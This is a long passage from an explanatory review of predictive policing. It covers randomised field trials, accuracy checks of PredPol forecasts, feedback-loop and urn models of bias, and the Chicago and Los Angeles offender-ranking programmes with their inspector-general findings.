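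Only the model's slope is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the model did better than the analyst. The slopes differ by 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67 if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The slope may not measure deterrence. Officers visited the boxes when they had spare time, and days with many burglaries leave less of it. Days with less crime would then have more patrol even if the patrols did not prevent any crime. The random draw determined only which map officers carried, not how long they spent in the boxes.

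A direct comparison of the days avoids this problem, and the paper's own counts make it possible.

| Division | Crimes on the model's days | Crimes on the analyst's days |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 in 62 days | 347 in 62 days |
| North Hollywood | 611 in 70 days | 732 in 82 days |
| Southwest | 981 in 117 days | 986 in 117 days |

In North Hollywood, that is 8.7 crimes a day against 8.9, and the totals are almost the same everywhere. Patrols may still have prevented crime, because officers patrolled boxes on both kinds of day. But the randomised comparison provides no sign that sending officers to the model's boxes prevented noticeably more crime than sending them to the analyst's, though random variation could hide a difference of a few per cent.

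### Philadelphia

In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues studied how police should use a forecast. They used HunchLab, in which they had no financial interest. For each of 20 police districts, the software selected three boxes, each 500 feet wide, for an eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly divided the districts into four groups of five.

In one group, officers heard about the boxes at roll call and paid attention to them when they could. A second group also assigned a marked police car to the boxes, and a third assigned an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes. The control districts had no access to the software and carried on as usual. The trial covered property crime in the summer of 2015 and, after a new random draw, violent crime the following winter.

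Each box is only slightly larger than a city block, so officers had to drive through the surrounding streets to patrol it. The researchers therefore counted crimes in both the boxes and the ring of cells around them. The table shows the results relative to the control districts.

| Police response | Property crime | 95 per cent range for property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness only | 11% higher | 57% lower to 175% higher | 56% higher |
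| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 57% lower to 184% higher | 4% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher | 24% higher |

The drop in property crime with marked cars is the most encouraging result, but it isn't statistically significant and is based on very few crimes. In the five control districts together, the areas the software selected had 68 property crimes during the trial's shifts over three months. A 31 per cent fall from that level is about four crimes per district. Violent crime was rarer, with 24 offences in the same control areas, so the apparent increases are very weak evidence of a real rise.

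Deterrence could explain why a marked car would reduce crime more than an unmarked one. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite interviews in which more than 130 offenders imagined two police cars driving past. Twenty-three per cent said they would give up for the day, but 63 per cent said they would offend at another time or place. In the trial, however, property crime also seemed lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, though this result was not significant either. The comparison with unmarked cars is also uncertain, because some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars.

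CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a US Justice Department assessment, concludes that on balance the trial did not have its intended effects on crime. It also calls the rise in violent crime under the awareness-only approach statistically significant, but Ratcliffe and colleagues report that it was not.

The software might have done better under normal conditions. The trial required three boxes even in quiet districts, and the program varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had got bored of returning to the same place. The researchers also didn't send marked cars to hot spots from an ordinary map for comparison, so if the cars did reduce property crime, they might have done so just as well without HunchLab.

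### The check in Plainfield

In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the American news organisation The Markup tested the accuracy of 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. The forecasts came from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. Each forecast was for one type of crime, in a box roughly 500 feet wide, during a shift of about 11 hours. Fewer than 100, or under half a per cent, matched a crime later reported to police.

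That share was bound to be low, because the software issued about 80 forecasts a day while police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. Even if every crime had matched a separate forecast, only 1.4 per cent of the forecasts would have been correct. The low share therefore doesn't show whether the software picked the riskier parts of town.

The share of crimes that the forecasts predicted is more informative. They predicted 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), which calls the software slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map".

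The software predicted robberies and aggravated assaults in Plainfield better than chance. On average, about nine boxes for these crimes were active at any one time. At the generous width of 600 feet that The Markup used, they covered about 2 per cent of the city's six square miles. About three of the 139 reported offences would have fallen inside boxes placed at random, and 20 fell inside the software's boxes. For burglary, the figures were about four of 116 for random boxes and eight for the software's. A map of past crimes would also have done better than chance, but the journalists did not test one.

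To allow for deterrence, the Plainfield analysis excluded the 129 forecasts where an officer had visited the box during the shift. Including them made no significant difference. Plainfield's officials said that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that these visits were coincidences. Deterrence therefore can't explain many of the misses in Plainfield. In a city where officers regularly went to the boxes, every crime they prevented would count as a wrong forecast under the same measure.

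The measure also leaves out crimes that nobody reported. The Markup cites a federal finding that only 41 per cent of victims of violent crime had told the police. Some forecasts counted as wrong may therefore have correctly predicted unreported crimes. Above all, the Plainfield data can't show whether forecasts reduce crime, because the police there hardly acted on them.

### What software adds to a map

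None of the field trials shows that software prevents more crime than a good map of past crimes. The Shreveport trial compared software with ordinary maps and found no clear difference. The Los Angeles trial compared it with analysts who tended to follow the latest crimes instead of long-term hot spots, and the Philadelphia trial had no group that used ordinary maps. Software may still have a small advantage over maps, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for hot-spot patrols in general.

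*Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024) concludes that patrols do more good the more closely they target specific places and times. Better forecasts could in principle make patrols more effective. But the riskiest places often stay the same for months, so an experienced officer may learn little from a new map each morning. RAND thinks predictive maps may be more useful where many patrol officers are new to the area.

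Software may also help if it gives a clue to the cause of the crime. In Newark, New Jersey, risk terrain modelling linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. This resembles problem-oriented policing, in which police look for the cause of repeated crimes and try to remove it. Youth Endowment Fund's *Problem oriented policing* (2025) combined 11 studies and found that the approach was associated with a 24 per cent reduction in violent crime. Those studies didn't test forecasting software, but their results suggest that what police do at a hot spot matters at least as much as how they find it.

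### The end of PredPol and what came after

PredPol spread widely despite the thin evidence. In 2019, the company said that 60 American police departments used its software, most of them medium-sized. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol sent police more than 5.9 million forecasts between 2018 and 2021, and its software may have influenced patrols affecting more than one in 33 US residents. The article also reports that the software forecast crime less often in whiter and richer neighbourhoods.

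Several departments stopped using the software because they couldn't see what benefit they were getting for the money. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year and $15,500 for another. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino told The Markup. But Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

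Elgin, Illinois, also stopped using the software. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions, and the company warned her department that the software might not work well in places with little crime. Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that its police learned little from the software, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review from July 2026. The Los Angeles police department dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general had found too little data to show whether the software reduced crime.

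Geolitica was moving away from forecasting before it closed. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. San Ramon chose the cheapest. When Geolitica closed, SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crime.

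Software that directs patrols therefore outlasted PredPol, and many governments remain interested in it. *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024) cites a 2022 index that counted 69 countries using AI for "smart policing", a broader category than crime forecasting. By 2021, at least 14 British police forces had used or considered predictive tools.

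In August 2025, the British government announced plans for an interactive map that would show where crime is likely to happen across England and Wales, using data from police, councils and social services. It hopes to have the map working by 2030.

The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviews 62 papers of British research and lists 49 factors associated with demands on the police, such as deprivation, which is linked to burglary. According to the review, these associations do not prove cause. The factors may help to forecast where officers will be needed, but only a trial can show whether sending officers there prevents crime.

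## Can place forecasts repeat the bias of past policing?

Place forecasts can repeat the bias of past policing because they start from police records, which are an uneven sample of crime. A crime enters the records only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it. The number of records from a street therefore depends on how much crime there is, how readily people there call the police, and how much time officers spend looking. Where officers look affects the number of recorded drug sales much more than the number of recorded burglaries, because drug sales have no victim to report them.

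Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives an example from New York, where police began to concentrate on minor offences in the 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Arrests by the officers who patrol public housing rose from none to 3,769, while arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. A model fitted to these arrests would have shown marijuana possession moving from the subway to public housing, when in fact the police had changed where they looked.

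Victims' reports also depend on the police, but less directly. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which having 10 per cent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.5 per cent rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. In Milwaukee, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat a man named Frank Jude. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that people's willingness to report crime depends more on how just they think the police are than on how effective they think they are.

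### How a feedback loop works

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. Police use these records to forecast crime and send every patrol to the first district, where officers record five new crimes each day. After ten days the records stand at 110 and 40. The first district's share has risen from 60 to 73 per cent, although the amount of crime has not changed. The forecast now looks better supported because no officers were in the second district to record the crimes that would have contradicted it.

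The result depends on how police divide their patrols and on whether residents' reports count too. In the table, officers find five crimes a day in total. In the last two rows, the residents of each district also report five a day.

| Patrols go to | Residents' reports | First district's share after ten days | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading district only | None | 73% | 100% |
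| Both, in proportion to records | None | 60% | 60% on average |
| The leading district only | Five a day in each district | 64% | 67% |
| Both, in proportion to records | Five a day in each district | 55% | 50% |

The old bias grows when all patrols go to the district with the most recorded crime, and it persists when patrols are divided in proportion to each district's recorded crime. It fades only in the last row, where patrols go to both districts and residents report crime equally in each. PredPol flagged only the highest-ranked cells, which is closer to the first case.

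### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the loop with a Pólya urn, a standard model of self-reinforcing processes. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each in district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and its colour determines which district the only officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

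The chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit. If the two districts have equal crime, the λs cancel, and the chance is simply A's existing share of the records. The long-run share is then a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting balls. With 60 red and 40 black, it will usually end up between 50 and 70 per cent, and no amount of further patrolling will correct it.

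If the rates differ even slightly, the share of patrols sent to the district with more crime tends to 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, where the second district should get just over half of the patrols. The shift can be extremely slow. Ignoring chance, two districts at these rates that began with 50 records each would need about 150,000 between them before the second held two-thirds. The shift is much faster if old records expire, as they did in PredPol after a year.

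The team also ran the urn with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most records, the busier should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. When the urn counted only crimes that officers discovered, and 1 per cent of the balls expired each day, that area's share rose to 100 per cent. When residents' reports carried equal weight, the share settled only about three points too high, at about 60 per cent by the team's formula. Accurate reports from the public would therefore remove most of the runaway effect.

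Ensign and colleagues propose removing the rest by deleting some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90 per cent of police visits are to one district, the department deletes 90 per cent of the crimes officers find there before updating the forecast, and 10 per cent of those they find in the other district. Suppose officers make 1,000 visits and find a crime on one visit in ten in both districts. They log 90 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second, and nine remain in each after the deletions. Crimes reported by victims stay in the data. A police department could do this without seeing or changing the vendor's code. In simulations of PredPol, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around each district's true share of crime.

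The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol visit. If all patrols go to one district, the correction deletes everything they find and provides no information about the other. It also assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail without that assumption. For example, if officers search more people per hour in one district than in the other, the correction does not remove the resulting bias.

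### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

The Oakland figures came from a simulation that Isaac and the statistician Kristian Lum had published in 2016. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's drug crime records and noted which 150-metre-wide squares it would have flagged. They then estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the census.

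The estimates showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city. The police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were poor and not white, and so were the algorithm's predictions. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and other groups at 1.5 times that rate for white residents. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming a 20 per cent chance that police would discover additional crimes in a flagged square. This significantly raised the algorithm's estimate of the risk there relative to other squares.

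The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights group where both researchers had worked, defends this assumption on the grounds that most drug use happens indoors and about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing. PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. HRDAG replies that the researchers chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police, and that any unevenly recorded crime would cause the same problem. Isaac also points to emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime, among other offences.

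The reply is right about the mechanism, but we can't use the Oakland figures to estimate how biased burglary forecasts would become, because drug records depend unusually heavily on where police look.

That simulation also did not compare the algorithm with the maps police would otherwise use. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Baltimore by simulating 300 days of patrols guided by PredPol's algorithm or by density maps of the past month's or past year's crimes. They tried all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, reports from the public or none, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, and the detected crimes fed into the next day's forecast.

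PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of police. But its patrols became more unevenly spread among neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, while patrols based on the one-month map did so in six and those based on the one-year map did so in three. An ordinary map can therefore produce a feedback loop too, and PredPol's early advantage might not last.

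In the simulation, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white ones in most settings when it used records of all crimes. The simulation treats Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes, gives every crime the same 40 per cent chance of being reported, and assumes that patrols deter no crime. It can therefore show how each method adds to a bias, but not whether the records were already biased.

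### What happened to arrests

Two of PredPol's founders answered the critics with data from real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when officers carried the model's maps with arrests on days when they carried a crime analyst's. It found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested, either across the three divisions or inside the boxes.

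Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the model chose them, though total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime in the model's boxes. In two divisions, arrests per recorded crime were about the same in the model's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. In the third, Foothill, they were lower in the model's boxes, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9 per cent.

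This is good evidence that the software did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests that analysts' choices were already producing. But if those choices were biased, software with the same bias would have produced the same result. The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the model was updated every morning with records from both the software's days and the analysts' days.

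Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) found a less reassuring pattern in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, police there added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol forecast, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers saw with similar ones they did not see.

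Serious property and violent crime fell by about 30 per cent in the boxes officers saw, although the estimate is only just statistically significant. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime also fell, with no matching fall for Black people, and the patrols made Black people disproportionately likely to be arrested in traffic incidents. Jabri had no record of where officers went, and the result comes from one place, but it reflects ordinary use of the software.

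If patrols deter burglary, a flagged box produces fewer burglary records and its future risk score falls. Reports of gunfire, which PredPol also used there, rose in the boxes, which would raise their scores. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. In a Pittsburgh experiment on violent crime, about 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, so they added few arrest records that could influence later forecasts. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the study of that experiment, still warns of feedback where police rely on data about drug arrests or other victimless crimes.

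### When the data come from victims

PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and HunchLab's makers said their crime data came from victims. This largely answers the objection that police create the data by patrolling, but it does not account for differences in who calls the police.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across the city's 19 districts. The team generated six years of artificial crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes, and fitted a self-exciting model like PredPol's to the rest. Each day the model chose 50 hot spots of one square kilometre each.

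In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, the model found only 20 per cent as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported the crime, it found 126 per cent. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy to be flagged. The simulation included no feedback. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the fault lay in the data.

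One remedy, dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places, because reporting also varies by chance from cell to cell. To correct that, a city would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. This can reveal an unusual reporting pattern, but not how much crime is missing from the records.

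It is also unclear which racial groups lose most from uneven reporting in the United States. Isaac cites a long-running national survey in which non-white victims were much less likely to report crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of assaults in which Black victims of Black offenders reported 44 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any racial pairing of victim and offender. Police who rely on forecasts based on victims' reports may therefore send too many patrols to a minority neighbourhood in one city and too few in another.

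### Where the forecasts fell

The simulations show what could happen. The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo examined PredPol's actual forecasts, comparing those for 38 American cities and counties with census data on block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in block groups that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in four places and Latino residents in seven. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the Latino share of the population in neighbourhoods where PredPol recommended focusing patrols was three times the city average, according to The Markup.

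Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so comparing whole block groups could hide or exaggerate a disparity. The journalists therefore examined the individual blocks within 131 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In nearly two-thirds of them, the forecasts clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents.

These figures show a disparity in where the forecasts fell, but not its cause. The software may have repeated biased records, or some of these neighbourhoods may have had more burglaries and robberies, in which case their residents had the most to gain from effective patrols. The Markup had no independent count of crime to test these explanations. It also asked for data on what police did with the forecasts, but most departments refused. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the forecast areas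 were the same whether or not PredPol had made a forecast that day.

PredPol's founders knew about the disparity. A 2018 study led by one of them found that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

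### The people a map does not name

Extra patrols can protect a neighbourhood or burden it, depending partly on what officers do there. A parked police car may deter a burglar without disturbing the neighbours, but officers who stop and question people burden everyone who lives on the street, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The Markup cites a study which found that Operation Impact, a New York programme that increased policing in hot spots, lowered the educational performance of Black boys from those neighbourhoods, an effect that did not depend on any forecast or list naming them.

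RAND's claim that labelling places seems to raise fewer problems than labelling people is therefore only partly right. A place forecast doesn't mark anyone as dangerous, and it usually burdens each resident less than being on an offender list would. But it affects far more people, and where the records are skewed it can affect the same people year after year. They may never learn that a forecast brought the police to their street, and they have no entry of their own to challenge. Residents of a district like Usaquén face the opposite harm, because they suffer more crime than the map shows and the patrols go elsewhere.

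## How are people ranked as likely offenders, and what followed?

Each person on an offender list has their own entry, with a name, a score and often a photograph, unlike the residents of a hot spot. Police can calculate the score by adding up points, as Los Angeles did, or by fitting a statistical model to past cases, as Chicago did.

### From points to probabilities

Criminologists were scoring people long before police had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He looked at 21 factors, such as work record, and gave each man one point for every factor that put him in a group with a better-than-average parole record. Men with more points broke parole less often.

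A checklist of this kind calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the person, such as the number of arrests, and each w is the number of points it earns. Whoever designs the checklist can set the points by judgement. The total puts people in order, but it doesn't give anyone's chance of offending, and a person with 40 points may not be twice as dangerous as a person with 20.

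A statistical model takes its weights from past cases and can turn the total into a probability. A common method, logistic regression, uses the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

The computer chooses the b values that best fit the records of who later offended and who didn't. Suppose b₀ is −7, having been shot adds 1.5, each arrest for violence adds 0.7, and every ten years of age over 20 subtracts 1. A 20-year-old who has never been shot or arrested for violence has a risk of 0.09 per cent. A 20-year-old who has been shot and has two arrests for violence has a risk of 1.6 per cent, and a 40-year-old with the same history has a risk of 0.2 per cent.

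Analysts can check a predicted probability against what later happens. If a model gives each of 1,000 people a 2 per cent risk of offending, about 20 of them should go on to offend. But "offend" usually means that the police recorded an offence, so a well-calibrated model may be predicting arrests rather than crimes.

### Points in Los Angeles

Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) began in the Newton area of Los Angeles in September 2011. Its designers compared removing violent offenders from a neighbourhood to laser surgery on a tumour. One part of the programme sent patrols to hot spots of gun crime, while another, the Chronic Offender Program, selected people as likely offenders.

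The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2019) describes how analysts scored people. They looked for violence or guns in arrest reports, investigation reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning someone. They then gave points to anyone they picked out.

| What the analyst counted | Points at first | Points from 2017 |
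|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Being on parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contacts" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

For example, a gang member on probation with three arrests for violence in the past two years, two of them involving a gun, and four quality contacts would score 24 under the first rules and 39 under the second. Under either set of rules, a single armed robbery can count twice, once for the violence and once for the gun.

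The rules left a lot to the analyst's judgment. The documents didn't define a quality contact, though police staff explained it as an interview card that mentioned a gun. The documents also didn't specify how to decide who was a gang member, or how to treat an arrest that led to no conviction. This could create a feedback loop, because officers who watch someone closely have more chances to make an arrest, and each new arrest for violence added five points whether or not a court later found the person guilty.

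The 12 people with the highest totals in each police area went on its list. Because the number was fixed, a quiet area had as many "chronic offenders" as a violent one. Officers could then receive a bulletin with each person's photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history. The approved version included a warning that it did not give officers grounds to stop or arrest the person.

### The model in Chicago

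Chicago's police used six models in succession from 2012. A team led by Miles Wernick at the Illinois Institute of Technology built them, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The first five were versions of the Strategic Subject List, which gave each person a risk score. The sixth, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, put people into risk tiers instead.

All six estimated whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the last two looked 18 months ahead. The fifth version used eight facts about each person:

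- how often they had been the victim of a shooting
- how often they had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- their arrests for violence
- their arrests for carrying or using weapons unlawfully
- their arrests for drugs
- whether police had recorded them as belonging to a gang
- their age at their latest arrest
- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling

The sixth version dropped drug arrests and gang membership. Neither version used race, but racial differences in policing can affect scores through arrest records. The inspector general notes that the people with scores had the same demographic make-up as the people arrested in Chicago.

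The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* (2017), a public data set with names removed, gives scores from 0 to 500. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 400 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a shooting. The city did not publish the weights used to calculate them. The inspector general reports that younger people scored higher. A press analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database found that having been the victim of a shooting or assault predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession did.

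According to the same analysis, the model gave no separate scores for shooting someone and being shot, so a young man could rank high mainly because other people had attacked him. An officer who saw his score could not tell from it whether the man needed protection, surveillance or both.

Wernick compared the method to the way medicine linked smoking to lung cancer. In an interview quoted in Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?*, he said that not every smoker falls ill, but smoking greatly raises the risk. The comparison is fair as a description of statistical risk, but police who overestimate a person's risk may do much more than a doctor making the same mistake, who would probably just advise a smoker to quit.

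### Why most people on a list are harmless

The base rate was 1 per cent in the earlier example of people on parole, but it is much lower in the population as a whole. In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 500 will commit a shooting in the next year. A model flags 10,000 people, including 300 of those 500.

| | Will commit a shooting | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
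| Not flagged | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The model flags 1 per cent of adults, and that group includes 60 per cent of the future shooters. A flagged person is 60 times as likely to commit a shooting as an adult picked at random. Few real models perform nearly this well, yet 97 per cent of the people this one flags are false positives.

The general formula is

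precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s is the share of future shooters whom the model flags, and f is the share of everyone else whom it flags. Here b is 0.05 per cent, s is 60 per cent and f is 0.97 per cent. To reach a precision of 50 per cent while still catching 300 shooters, the model could flag only 300 harmless people. That would mean reducing f to about 0.03 per cent, or one harmless adult in every 3,300.

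The original model classifies 990,100 of the million adults correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate. But a model that flagged nobody would be 99.95 per cent accurate.

Police can improve precision by shortening the list. If the 1,000 people with the highest scores included 80 future shooters, precision would rise to 8 per cent, but the list would miss 420 of the 500. They can also predict something more common. Chicago's models counted victims as well as offenders, covered 18 months instead of a year, and scored only people with a recent arrest. These choices raise the base rate and so tend to raise precision, without making the model better at telling a shooter from a victim.

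A list with low precision can still be useful. If a visit persuaded one in ten of the future shooters not to shoot anyone, visiting all 10,000 people would prevent 30 people from committing shootings, or one for about every 333 visits. That might be worthwhile if the visitor offers a job or counselling. It is much harder to justify if police search the home, because each year they would search 9,700 homes where nobody was going to shoot anyone.

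### What the Chicago list achieved

Police first tried the list in a 2013 pilot. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), the RAND researchers who also studied the Shreveport trial, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. The list then had 426 people, and police referred them to district commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action.

People weren't put on the list at random, so the team used propensity scoring to build a comparison group. They estimated each person's chance of being listed from their age, criminal record and social network, then compared listed and unlisted people with similar chances.

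People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. The pilot had no measurable effect on homicides across the city. But police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting, and extra contact with officers didn't explain the difference. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in shootings.

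Another possible explanation is that the people on the list may have been more violent than the comparison group in ways the records missed, which the statistical matching can't rule out. Under either explanation, the arrests are poor evidence that the predictions were good. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil makes this point in *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), on her blog mathbabe. The police had cited the share of arrested people who were on the list as a sign of its accuracy, but if officers use the list to decide whom to arrest, that share will rise even if the list is wrong.

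The pilot also tested the police response as much as the prediction. Commanders had received little practical guidance on what to do with the names. As in Shreveport, a better response to the same predictions might have had more effect.

The study evaluated the first version of the model. When the study came out, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. According to the inspector general, nobody had evaluated versions two to five.

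By July 2018, the programme had grown to include scores for 399,412 people. The police scored everyone with at least one arrest in the four years before the calculation, even if the arrest was over a minor traffic matter. They did not score people who had a gunshot wound but no arrest, because they had no identification number for victims. The programme therefore left out some of the people it might have protected.

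A single arrest was enough for a score, so the usual defence that high-risk people are already under supervision didn't apply to everyone with a score. The model counted arrests even if prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the person.

The Chicago Police Department used the scores to help choose people for Custom Notifications, in which police and others visited a person at risk. The department said these visits reminded people of the consequences of crime and connected them to social services, and it tried to involve friends and family. But under the department's order, someone who had received a visit could face harsher charges after a later arrest. District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read.

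Many officers misunderstood the list. One district commander guessed that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16.3 per cent were confirmed as members in the police's data. Another officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang. The only training material described the third version, and two commanders told the inspector general that they knew of no formal training.

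The scores were also out of date, because the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. A teenager scored at 17 might still have had the same score at 19, whatever had happened since. Some records showed people committing crimes after their recorded deaths. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

### What the Los Angeles review found

The Los Angeles inspector general examined a much smaller list. When the police suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018, its database held 637 people, of whom 234 were active cases. Their point totals ranged from 0 to 101, and about 59 per cent had 25 points or fewer.

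In many areas the points had little to do with who was on the list. The database included 112 people with no points, apparently because some areas had added people whom detectives or patrol officers recommended. Of the eight areas the inspector general visited, two did not use the point system, five accepted informal referrals, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Among the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 per cent had no more than one arrest for violence counted in their scores, and about half had none for a gun crime.

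The analysts often ignored the formula, so it can't be blamed for these choices, but it made them look more rigorous than they were. In some areas, staff calculated a person's points only after someone had suggested the name, so that they could enter it in the database.

The programme seems to have affected most people on the list less than its critics feared. Almost 30 per cent had no recorded follow-up. When officers made parole or probation checks or otherwise tried to contact people, they failed to find them about 70 per cent of the time. The inspector general traced one complaint and one use of force to the programme.

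Those numbers are only mildly reassuring, because for about half of the entries in the database, the inspector general could not tell whether the programme had led to the event. About a third of all entries recorded arrests, and for most of these the link to the programme was also unclear. More than one person may have objected, even though there was only one complaint, because half of the areas visited didn't send letters telling people they were on the list. In one area, officers were instructed in bulletins to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

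The racial make-up of the active list was close to that of people arrested for serious violence. Latino people made up 53 per cent of the list and 49 per cent of those arrests, and Black people made up 31 and 34 per cent respectively. The list therefore added little to any bias in the arrests, but this comparison can't measure that bias.

The evidence that LASER reduced crime came from Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that had helped to design it and received about $413,000 from its budget. The firm reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That fall covers one area in one year, when police were using both the list and hot spot patrols. In the parts of Newton that had only the chronic offender component, gun crime fell by 2 per cent, according to CEBCP's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, a database of policing studies at George Mason University.

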